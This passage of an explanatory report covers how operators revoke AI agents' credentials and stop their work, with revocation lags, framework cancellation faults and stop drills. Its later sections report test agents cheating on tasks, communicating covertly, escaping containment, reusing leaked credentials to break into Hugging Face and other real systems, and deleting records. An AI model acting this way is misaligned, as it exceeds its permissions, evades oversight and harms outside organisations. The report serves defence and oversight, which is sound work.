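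Further tests used more harmful actions. In six cases, a model received a misleading instruction to reuse an old handle to change a file, alter the project's version history or send data over the network. PORTICO blocked all six actions, while the system without revocation carried them out.

Refusing an expired handle seems to matter more than hiding it from the agent. No forbidden action went through under PORTICO, or in a version that made the same checks but kept a broad set of options visible. The agent made 84 blocked attempts in the broad version and 67 under PORTICO. In another small test, the broad version had fewer blocked attempts, with 39 compared with 48 under PORTICO.

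The agent completes fewer tasks under PORTICO. On one set of coding tasks, it finished 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. About 8% of the runs with the fixed list strayed outside the contract, while none did under PORTICO. On real software projects, the agent finished 31 of 42 runs in one series under PORTICO and all 42 under a system without revocation. Santos-Grueiro attributes the failures to contracts that ended access too early or gave no way to restore it, and to models that didn't request permission again. For example, a task can easily need another edit after the tests pass, when access may already have ended.

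PORTICO's guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- Every action passes through PORTICO. If the agent can reach a file or the network another way, the contract has no effect there.
- PORTICO correctly identifies which file or service each command affects, and what the command does to it.
- The contract is right. If somebody grants too much, PORTICO enforces the mistake.
- PORTICO handles requests one at a time, or checks the handle again immediately before each action. Otherwise an action that it has just approved can take effect after the subtask ends.

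Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long it takes to write a contract, which could decide whether anyone uses the method for everyday work.

The purchasing company could have applied the same idea by letting the agent write to the document system only between the approval of an order and the supplier's confirmation. The agent would have had far fewer chances to sign the delivery contract, but it could still have signed it during that window.

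### Measured revocation lags

A large cloud provider checks credentials on many servers, and each server may keep its own copy of the records. After somebody deletes a key, the servers update at different times. In a study for the security company Aikido, *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) measured this delay at Google. In each of ten trials, the testers created an API key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

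The median delay was about 16 minutes, and the range was from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23. Google took only about five seconds to stop accepting a deleted service-account key and about a minute for a newer type of key for Gemini, its AI model. Leon cites an earlier finding by the researcher Eduard Agavriloae that a deleted access key for Amazon's cloud worked for about four more seconds, long enough to create new credentials.

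The table adds ERNW's measurements of Microsoft's services and shows how many attempts the purchasing agent could make in each period:

| Credential or service | Measured lag | Attempts at 10 calls a second |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key, longest trial | Nearly 23 minutes | 13,800 |
| Google API key, median | About 16 minutes | 9,600 |
| Google API key, shortest trial | Nearly 8 minutes | 4,800 |
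| Microsoft Exchange, with continuous evaluation | About 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| Newer Gemini API key | About 1 minute | 600 |
| Microsoft SharePoint and Teams, with continuous evaluation | About 10 seconds | 100 |
| Google service-account key | About 5 seconds | 50 |
| Amazon access key | About 4 seconds | 40 |

Some of these attempts would fail, because some servers reject the key before others do. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one of Leon's trials and 5% in another. In a separate test from three of Google's regions, the median success rate over the whole period was about 49% for machines in the US and Europe and 22% for those in Asia. At 49%, about 4,700 of the purchasing agent's 9,600 calls would succeed.

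Agent software commonly retries failed requests, so failures may slow an agent down only a little. At a 5% success rate, a request would need 20 attempts on average, which takes this agent two seconds. Its operator might notice only the slight delay.

These are small studies, and the lags could be longer in other conditions. Leon's team limited its request rate, so it couldn't tell whether a faster attacker would have kept finding a server that still accepted the credential for longer. Measurements of Microsoft's services are also limited. Before ERNW's tests, Fabian Bader had timed revocation in 15 scenarios on Microsoft Graph, but only once each.

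Customers wouldn't expect the delay from Google's descriptions. When a user deletes an API key, Google tells them on its website that the key can no longer be used. Google Cloud's *Creating and managing API keys* also describes a deleted key as unusable, although its owner can restore it for 30 days. Google at first closed Aikido's report without planning a fix. On 22 May 2026, it reopened the report as a P0 bug, the most urgent category, but it doesn't appear to have announced a fix since.

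Google is phasing out the slow keys for Gemini. Its AI Studio now creates only the newer type, called authorization keys, and Google has scheduled the Gemini API to reject the older standard keys from September 2026. This won't help customers who use standard keys for Google's other services. Leon found the same delay with keys for Maps and BigQuery, a database service.

### The order of withdrawal

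The purchasing company should withdraw the agent's access in an order that prevents each step from undoing the last:

1. Stop the issuer from creating or renewing credentials for the agent. If the company leaves this until later, the agent can replace a token as soon as somebody revokes it. In Entra ID, an administrator can disable the agent's identity or, as Microsoft also suggests, set a policy that blocks a whole category of agents.
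2. Block the agent at every service or gateway it uses. The credentials it already holds may work for minutes or hours, and the first step does nothing about them. A gateway that holds all three credentials can stop the agent at once.
3. End its open sessions and revoke its refresh tokens. This catches access that the block missed, and prompts services that support pushed events to refuse the agent's current tokens.
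4. Delete its keys at the services that accept them. Deletion can take more than 20 minutes to reach every server, and the block protects the company in the meantime.
5. Test the old credentials.
6. Watch the logs for any request that a service accepts after the withdrawal.

If the supplier offers no way to block the agent except deleting its key, the company should delete the key immediately after stopping renewals and assume that orders can still go through for a while.

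The block should be set somewhere the agent can't change it. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* found in tests in Amazon's cloud that an automated intruder with administrator rights could reverse most changes to its own account within seconds, but could not reverse a block set for the whole organisation.

A planned key replacement follows a different order from an emergency one. In Google's checklist for a leaked Gemini key, the customer creates a new key, switches the application to it and only then disables the old one, so that the application keeps working. That order is sensible for a key that might have leaked, but if somebody is already using the key to take data, it gives them extra time, and the 23 minutes don't begin until the customer deletes the key.

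The company also doesn't always have to revoke every credential. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced that administrators can now revoke one type of credential during a security incident, whereas the emergency controls previously revoked all of a user's credentials. If a thief has stolen only an agent's personal access token, the agent's owner can now keep working through other logins. A company that isn't sure what the thief took should still revoke all of the user's credentials.

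Disabling an agent in Entra ID leaves its permissions and group memberships in place. If somebody enables it again, even by mistake, it regains the use of every permission without a new approval. This is convenient if the company plans to restart the agent. Otherwise, an administrator should remove the permissions once any investigation no longer needs a record of them.

Testing a deleted Google API key once isn't enough. If 5% of requests still succeed at random, ten tests will all be refused about 60% of the time, and it takes 59 refusals in a row to bring the chance of missing a working key below 5%. Even then, the success rate may change a few minutes later. Leon recommends treating the deletion as a 30-minute operation, so the tester should keep trying for at least that long.

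The block from step 2 can also make the test misleading, because the supplier may refuse a request from a blocked address even though the key still works from any other address. The tester should use a machine that the block doesn't cover.

Google's logs group rejected requests from all of a project's deleted keys under a single label, "apikey:UNKNOWN", so a rejected request might come from the thief or from a forgotten program still trying a key deleted last year. Successful requests are more useful in the first half hour because Google still lists them under the key itself.

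### Why a "revoked" message is no proof

Once the company has revoked the agent's token, the issuer's website will probably display the word "revoked". This may mean only that the issuer has updated its own records. Liu and colleagues studied agents that reach their tools through several gateways, each with its own copy of the agent's permissions. They divide a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
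|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The issuer's software has queued a message about it |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiving system has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun refusing the agent and has confirmed this |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect through any gateway during a set period |

A system that reports "revoked" at any of the first four stages can be wrong. For example, two revocations can produce identical records up to C3, after which one reaches every gateway and the other misses a gateway because of a broken connection. That gateway still has the old permissions, and the agent uses it to change a file. No program can distinguish these two cases using only the records up to C3.

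Liu and colleagues produced this failure on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways. They revoked the agent's access and then sent 225 calls, each of which would write a file or a database entry if a gateway let it through. When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

The experimenters then cut the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the issuer's software recorded a successful delivery. The gateways accepted all 112 calls, and all of them took effect. After the experimenters restored the connection, the gateways again refused every call. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines.

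The failure rate was almost 50% because half the gateways in the test lost their connection, so it doesn't indicate how often such connections fail in practice. But the experiment shows that a single broken link can leave an agent with full access through some gateways while every message about the revocation indicates success.

A further test used a live agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, that could react to the results of its calls. The experimenters revoked its access after its first tool call in each run. When all the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls across 17 runs. All of them failed, and it soon gave up. When the revocation message didn't reach the gateways, the agent made 344 more calls across 18 runs. All of them succeeded, and they led to 145 changes to files and databases. An agent tends to keep working when its calls succeed, so an undelivered revocation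 can lead to more damage than the number of calls after a successful revocation would suggest.

Confirmations from the gateways aren't quite enough either, because a call may have gone through before the last confirmation arrived. Liu and colleagues tested three definitions of a complete revocation on eight cases, and the revocation was complete in only one of them. A program that checked only as far as C3 wrongly approved the other seven, and one that checked as far as C4 wrongly approved five. A program that also looked for actual changes approved only the complete one. The researchers designed the cases themselves, so these results aren't error rates for real systems. Their program also keeps a record of any forbidden action that took effect, even if the missing confirmation arrives later.

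A second delivery route doesn't automatically fix the problem, because once a receiver has acknowledged a pushed message, the issuer's software no longer treats it as waiting and polling won't deliver it again. The system has to resend the revocation when a gateway's confirmation is missing, or let gateways read a separate log. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways with 20% of normal deliveries suppressed, adding an independent repair route reduced wrongly accepted calls from about 51 per gateway with log polling to fewer than one. With 50% suppressed, the repair route still worked well but exceeded the study's limit on messages.

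Until the missing confirmations arrive, the operator can hold the agent's new calls or check each one directly with the issuer. The delay is worthwhile for payments and signatures, but probably not for reading a price list.

Even a complete result covers only the gateways on the operator's list and the period that somebody watched. If an engineer set up a ninth gateway for a test and forgot it, the other eight can all confirm the revocation while the agent continues through the ninth. The purchasing company can't collect confirmations from its supplier's servers because it doesn't run them. It can ask the supplier when the old key was last accepted, which is better evidence than an assurance that the key was revoked.

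## Stopping work that is already under way and proving it has stopped

At 23:58 on 31 March, two minutes before it is due to stop, the purchasing agent orders 40 boxes of printer paper. The supplier's service checks the agent's key, accepts the order and queues it for the warehouse, which opens at eight the next morning. The company revokes the key at midnight, but the warehouse still ships the paper because filling an accepted order doesn't require the key.

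Services usually check a credential when a request arrives and don't check it again when they do the work. Several kinds of work can therefore outlast the agent's access:

- A queued job, like the paper order, waits at another system until that system is ready for it.
- A scheduled task starts at a set time. The agent may have created a job in the company's cloud account that emails the supplier about the delivery at 9:00. If the job runs under its own service account, revoking the agent's credentials won't stop it.
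- A callback is a request that another system sends when something has happened. When the paper ships, the supplier's service calls a web address at the company, and that call may start the agent again.
- A reservation holds goods, money or a time slot until somebody confirms or cancels it. The supplier may charge for a delivery slot that nobody cancelled.
- Another provider may have accepted part of the work. The supplier books a courier, which never received the agent's key and has no way of knowing that the company revoked it.

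Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. After stopping the agent, the business still has to find out whether the payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped.

### What a "stopped" message establishes

Operators use the word "stopped" for several different things. The table follows distinctions in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Zhu and Wang.

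| What the company knows | What this establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledged a cancellation request | The service received the request and may have tried to cancel | The work continues, perhaps because it has gone too far to cancel |
| The agent's process ended | One program stopped on one machine | Jobs, schedules and other agents that it started continue |
| The issuer revoked a token | Services will refuse that token, after any revocation lag | Services finish work they have already accepted, and other tokens obtained with the old one may still work |
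| No route to a new side effect remains | The agent's old authority can't cause further changes | Changes that it has already made remain |

Common agent protocols do not guarantee that a cancellation request will stop the work. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of two of them. Under A2A, a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks, a server attempts to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed". Under the Model Context Protocol, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". This is reasonable, since a remote system may have passed the point where it can still stop. But it means that an acknowledgement of the request does not prove to the operator that the work has stopped.

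A message from the operator's own machine can be wrong too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test of a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In each of three trials, the testers pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but each time the command ran to the end and finished its side effect.

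Cancellation works better when the program doing the work checks for it. In an experiment in *Nexus* (2026), a job had twelve stages, each of which waited 200 milliseconds and then wrote a record. The experimenters cancelled the job after three records. A version that checked for cancellation before each write wrote nothing more, while a version without the checks wrote all twelve. However, a check can't interrupt a stage halfway or recall a request the job has already sent to a model, so a developer who wants a job to stop quickly has to divide it into short stages.

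### Four promises in six frameworks

Most developers build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's steps and offers controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) sets out four promises that these controls imply and tests them in LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The test programs were small and used no AI model, so the results depended only on the frameworks.

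| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| While a run is paused for approval, none of its sensitive actions goes ahead | Broken in all five frameworks that can ask before acting |
| An action that a person rejects never happens | Broken in the same five, because the action has already happened |
| Resuming after a pause doesn't repeat an action | Broken in LangGraph and LangGraph.js, kept in the other three with an approval gate |
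| After the framework reports a cancellation or timeout, nothing more happens | Broken in all six for at least one kind of tool |

CrewAI is the framework without such an approval gate. It asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

The approval fault arises when a framework runs several branches of work at once. Suppose a support agent uses one branch to ask a manager to approve a refund and another to issue it. The framework pauses only the first branch, so the refund goes out while the manager is still reading the request. The manager couldn't prevent this by deciding faster, because the agent issues the refund in the same step as the request.

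Khan leaves open whether each gap is a bug or a choice, and a framework's maker could say that a pause was meant to cover only one branch. But Khan points out that LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which sounds like the whole run. Whatever the maker intended, a manager who clicks "reject" will expect the refund not to go through.

To find out when the fault occurs, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval request. All 577 actions on other branches in the same step as the request ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions after the request on its own branch ran during the pause, nor did any of the 331 actions on other branches in later steps. A developer using LangGraph can therefore avoid the fault by putting every sensitive action after the request for its approval, as long as the developer, not the model, decides the order.

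Whether cancellation worked depended on how the tool was written. In all five Python frameworks, a tool that ran in a separate thread could finish its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Tools written so that Python can interrupt them stopped in the three frameworks where Khan tested them, but the equivalent tools in LangGraph.js carried on. Timeouts varied even more. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the action had finished. OpenAI's SDK doesn't let developers set its timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, so they at least learn about the problem before the agent runs.

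Sturdier software solves only part of this. Khan also tested Temporal, an engine that companies use to keep long jobs running through crashes. Temporal didn't repeat completed actions, but actions on other branches still ran during a pause, and a tool could still finish after a cancellation unless it regularly reported back to the engine.

### How often models trigger the approval fault

The fault occurs only when a model requests a sensitive action and another action at the same time. Khan connected four models to LangGraph and ran each one 100 times on each of three tasks. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a sensitive action went ahead during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none. The sensitive action went ahead every time a model requested the actions together, so the differences between models come entirely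 from how often they did this.

The 18% rate is a poor guide to how often the fault occurs in everyday use, because Khan picked the three tasks for their tendency to trigger it. More natural tasks rarely triggered it. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that other researchers wrote, two models produced 71 batches of tool calls that included an action needing approval. None of those batches also included a harmless lookup, which was the combination earlier tests had looked for. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time.

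But 9 of GPT-4o's 52 batches did contain two sensitive actions. When Khan gave it tasks with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. These tasks were again hand-picked, but tasks that need more than one sensitive action aren't unusual. The reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks contain at least two. An operator who relies on a model's habit of acting one step at a time could lose that protection by changing the task or the model.

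There is less evidence from real users. Khan found 13 relevant incidents in the public bug reports of three projects, including actions that ran twice and runs that continued after cancellation. Five involved faulty handling of parallel approval requests, but none described an action going ahead while somebody was deciding whether to approve it. This may rarely happen, or people who reject an action may not check whether it happened anyway.

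### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that each tool must ask before it acts. It applies four rules:

1. If an action needs approval, the gate holds it until a person decides.
2. If the person rejects it, the gate refuses it from then on.
3. Each action has an identifier, and the gate releases each identifier only once.
4. After somebody cancels a run, the gate refuses all further actions from that run, even from a thread that nobody could stop.

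With SoundGate, the framework can still run its branches in the wrong order, but the refund waits for approval. When Khan sent the sensitive actions from the 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none went ahead without approval. On τ-bench, it added about a millisecond to each action and blocked no legitimate ones. A tool that can't reach SoundGate has to refuse to act, so a SoundGate outage stops the agent's work.

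This depends on every action passing through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to it, that tool keeps working and nobody gets a warning. Khan also had the operating system block the tools from every network address except the gate's, so a forgotten tool fails with an error the first time it tries to act on another system. The block covers only network traffic, so tools that can change shared files need a further restriction.

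An order also needs to keep the same identifier across retries. If the agent's software assigns a new one each time, the gate treats each attempt as a new order and may release them all.

The purchasing company could add these rules to its gateway in Frankfurt, which already holds the agent's credentials. The agent could then place orders only through that gateway. But the gateway forwarded the paper order at 23:58, and no gate on the company's side, including SoundGate, can call back an action after releasing it.

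### Zhu and Wang's procedure

Zhu and Wang, in their September 2026 paper, try to establish that an agent's old authority can no longer cause a new side effect at any provider. "Authority" here means a particular grant, such as the company's permission for the purchasing agent to order supplies until 31 March. The procedure works like this:

1. End the old authority. The company records in a durable ledger that the grant has ended, and from then on nobody can issue credentials or delegate work under it. Work that is already under way doesn't stop yet. The same entry fixes the list of providers to check and the list of messages already sent between them.
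2. Place a barrier at each provider. The provider adds an entry to its own log, and after that entry it refuses any action that relies on the old authority. It has to check at the last moment when it can still refuse. For each action under that authority that it accepted before the barrier and had not already closed, it issues a signed receipt.
3. Account for messages in transit. Every message has its own number, and the company matches each one to a single outcome: accepted, refused or expired. Otherwise the sender could report that it had nothing left to send and the receiver that it had nothing waiting, while a message was still on its way.
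4. Combine the providers' signed reports and give one of three answers: stopped, not stopped or cannot tell.

A provider uses the order of entries in its own log to decide what came before the barrier, so companies do not need to compare clocks. A worker that another party has also authorised can continue only after it switches to that party's authority.

If there is evidence that even one job is live, the answer is "not stopped", even if other reports are missing. If there is no such evidence but a report is missing or two reports conflict, the answer is "cannot tell". Waiting longer never changes either answer to "stopped".

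The prototype gave the expected outcome in all 17 test cases. The most useful comparison involved an action that a program had scheduled before the experimenters intervened:

| What the experimenters did | Did the scheduled action go through? |
|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation request, which the program acknowledged | Yes, in both cases |
| Ended the authority but placed no barrier | Yes, in the one case |
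| Ended the authority and placed a barrier | No, in both cases |

The barrier also held after a restart, and against a process that had loaded its records before the authority ended. So the barrier caused the refusal, and the acknowledgement made no difference. The cases ran on one local system with harmless records instead of real orders, and Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the expected answers. The results therefore show that the software follows its design, but not that a real supplier could or would do what the design requires of it.

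A supplier that offers no evidence can't be certified as having stopped, because from the outside, one with an order still waiting can look exactly like one with an empty queue. However carefully the company checks everything else, it can't tell the two apart unless the supplier can reliably report its remaining work, refuse it, or confirm that it has expired.

### The purchasing agent's last order

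Suppose the supplier does support the procedure. The company ends the agent's authority at midnight, and the supplier places its barrier five seconds later. Meanwhile the agent keeps ordering:

| Time | What the agent orders | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|
| 23:58:00 | Printer paper | Accepts the order, and issues a receipt once the barrier is in place |
| 00:00:03 | Pens | Also accepts the order and later issues a receipt |
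| 00:00:06 | Toner | Refuses |

The agent placed the pen order after its authority had ended but before the supplier had put its barrier in place. At 10 calls a second, up to 50 requests could arrive in those five seconds, and the supplier has to give a receipt for every order it accepted among them.

At 00:10 the company combines the reports. The supplier's report is complete, but the cloud provider's still lists the job that will email the supplier at 9:00. The web address that starts the agent when the paper ships is still active too, so the answer is "not stopped". An engineer deletes the job and turns off the address. Once the company confirms that every message sent under the old authority has an outcome, the next answer is "stopped".

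The paper and the pens will still arrive. Under Zhu and Wang's definition, delivery is part of an order the supplier has already accepted, not a new action. If the company doesn't want the goods, somebody has to cancel the orders, using their own authority and perhaps paying a fee.

An ordinary supplier probably offers a page for deleting keys and a list of recent orders, but no barrier or signed receipts, so the procedure's answer would permanently be "cannot tell". However, the company's gateway logs every order it forwards, including any that time out without a reply, and an employee can ask the supplier about each one. That is enough for printer paper. For larger purchases, the company's contract could require the supplier to refuse the agent's orders from a given time and to confirm in writing which ones it had already accepted.

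### Stop drills for groups of agents

An operator can find many of these leftovers by rehearsing an emergency before one happens. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent can no longer access systems and has stopped all activity. The article argues for running the drill while agents are working as a team.

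A test by Zhan and colleagues shows why. In a smart-home service, a planning agent produced a schedule with a mistake. An assistant read the schedule and began sending wrong commands to a lamp, while an unrelated agent controlled two other devices. The alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

| Response to the alarm | Wrong lamp commands afterwards | Commands from the unrelated agent |
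|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Block the planner's schedule | 13 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team, including the assistant | 0 | 10 |
| Block every device | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule at its source achieved nothing because the assistant had already read it. Cancelling queued commands wouldn't have helped much either. When the alarm came, 76 harmful actions across this service and seven other test workflows were still preventable, and agents had issued only one of them. The other 75 would have come from work that hadn't started.

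Airlock records which agent has read what, and blocks only the actions that the mistake could have affected. It couldn't repair the assistant's memory, so the assistant gave no correct answers after the alarm. In a stress test with a larger group of 63 agents, its central record lagged about 30 to 90 seconds behind events, and harmful actions got through in 21 of 22 runs.

Stopping a group of agents may not prevent agents started later from resuming the same activity. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal security tests, agents that were supposed to work separately used a shared software repository as a message board. Zhan and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but newly started agents built another board within two days. A drill should therefore include a restart to check whether the activity resumes.

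Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes giving a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending notice to a supplier. An employee withdraws the agent's permission halfway through, and somebody then checks independently what happened to the queue, the credentials and the delegated tasks. The purchasing company could run a similar drill in a test account:

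1. The purchasing agent places a dummy order that waits in a queue, schedules a job for ten minutes later and gives the translator a long document.
2. An engineer adds a job that starts if the agent stops sending a regular signal.
3. Halfway through the translation, the company withdraws the agent's access without warning the team that runs it.
4. Somebody from outside that team looks for running programs, waiting tasks and permissions that still work, and checks the test supplier's records for new orders.
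5. The company restarts the agents and checks that none of them resumes the old work.

The job in step 2 comes from *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), which points out that stopping an agent can itself start new work. Deochake's heartbeats have the opposite effect, because services refuse the workers when the signal is missing. The company has to disable such a job before stopping the agent. If the job exists because some service must keep running, a replacement has to take over first.

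Lu's plan for a coordinated shutdown relies on a record that agents can't edit, listing everything each agent has started or delegated. If the record is incomplete, the company may have to stop unrelated work to be sure of catching everything. The drill can also reveal gaps to fix in the record, because the checker can find jobs that are missing from it.

The company should set a time limit for the drill in advance. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* suggests judging control by whether people can stop an action "within the time the mission requires". It reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, after noticing unusual data transfers during a test in July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. An hour may be quick for a research team, but the purchasing agent can make 36,000 calls in that time.

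In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test advanced agents. These include drills and ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should check that their shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. Participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

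Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suggests that emergency controls may also need to cut the connection between agents and the machines that run their models, according to Gulf News. Cutting it would stop the agents from making new decisions, but the order for paper would stay in the supplier's queue.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act includes a duty to ensure that people can stop high-risk systems safely, but that duty doesn't apply yet. Vendors sometimes describe a stop button as already legally required. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) covers the launch of one such product and quotes a claim that the duty already applies. The article appeared on 27 July 2026, the same day an amendment postponing the duty came into force.

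Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

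The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus, moved these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. These dates come from the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Even then, Article 14 probably won't cover the purchasing agent, because buying office supplies isn't one of the listed uses. It would normally cover an agent that assesses loan applicants, because deciding whether a person is creditworthy is a listed use. Article 14 also doesn't specify whether a system has come to a halt if its queued jobs and delegated agents are still working. A provider could argue that stopping the main program is enough, but it would be hard to call that a safe state if payments were still going out.

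In the US, the main federal proposals are still bills. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* reports that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to remain technically able to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". California's governor has only asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs, according to Gulf News.

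The House bill puts the duty on the model's developer. Halting the model would stop the purchasing agent from placing new orders, and would stop every other customer's agents too, but the developer wouldn't know about the 40 boxes of paper.

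## Judging how much the gap adds to severe risks

If the purchasing agent keeps its supplier key after 31 March, it may order far too much paper and perhaps a few forklifts the company doesn't need. The company will lose some money and send most of the goods back. An agent with a forgotten key to a system that runs a city's water pumps, or to a system that stores passwords for a thousand other companies, could do much more harm. That harm would reach people who have never heard of the agent, and some of it might be irreversible.

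### From a leftover key to large harm

For lingering access to cause harm on that scale, four conditions usually have to hold together:

1. A credential still works on something critical.
2. An agent, or an attacker who controls one, is able to use that access to do serious damage.
3. Nobody notices for a long time.
4. Once somebody notices, there is no fast way to withdraw the access.

The time to notice and the time to withdraw limit how much an agent can do:

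harmful actions ≤ speed × (time to notice + time to withdraw).

An agent skilled enough to exploit a critical system is probably also better at avoiding notice and at getting new credentials, so multiplying a separate probability for each condition would probably understate the overall risk. If each of the four conditions had a one in ten chance, multiplying would give one in 10,000. If the agent's skill raised the chances of slow detection and slow withdrawal to one in two each, the risk would be one in 400, or 25 times higher. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones to replace them.

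### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software. Some agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems, and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI analysing the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable.

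OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 communicated without permission, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon worked out the answers by cheating, but expected the scoring software to check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

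OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and wasn't running the software that monitors agents' reasoning. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This finding may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation.

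Lingering credentials played a part. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and that still worked. Agents had also tried to open their own accounts, apparently without success, so getting in would have been harder without the exposed credentials. But the agents then used previously unknown software flaws, which expiry dates on credentials can't fix.

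Revoking credentials didn't hold the agents back for long either. After their activity crashed a shared service on 4 July, OpenAI revoked the credentials they had obtained and rebuilt the service. By 8 July the agents had found another way to reach the internet. They later obtained a key that let them create administrator credentials for that service, so revoking existing credentials would not have kept them out.

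OpenAI's security staff didn't realise what was happening until 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access. An agent as fast as the purchasing agent could make about 9.5 million calls in that time. Waiting one more hour for a token to expire would add 36,000 calls, or 0.4%. The incident was therefore a failure of containment and detection much more than of expiry. Another OpenAI team had seen some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't realise how significant it was.

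Hugging Face noticed sooner, which its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits to AI software that sorts security alerts. The company cut off the agents on 13 July, two days after they had broken in, and revoked the affected credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face a week later to revoke some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

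Hugging Face may also have been lucky. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The attack was already fading when the company cut off access. Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why so many runs ended at once.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached real targets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. In each case, Anthropic had given the model a security exercise and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.

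Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

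Anthropic may have thought it was obvious which systems the model was allowed to attack, but none of the prompts listed them, and the network didn't enforce the limit.

Anthropic's search eventually covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four incidents, which took place in seven runs. Such cases were therefore very rare in the search. But most of the other runs probably gave the model neither a reason to attack a target nor a way to reach one, so these counts can't be used to estimate a failure rate for agents with real access.

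Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation wouldn't have prevented a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, again without the usual safeguards, and that the model took unauthorised actions.

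### Which conditions have evidence

Each of the four conditions has been met somewhere, but not yet all together in a case that caused severe public harm.

| Condition | Evidence | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
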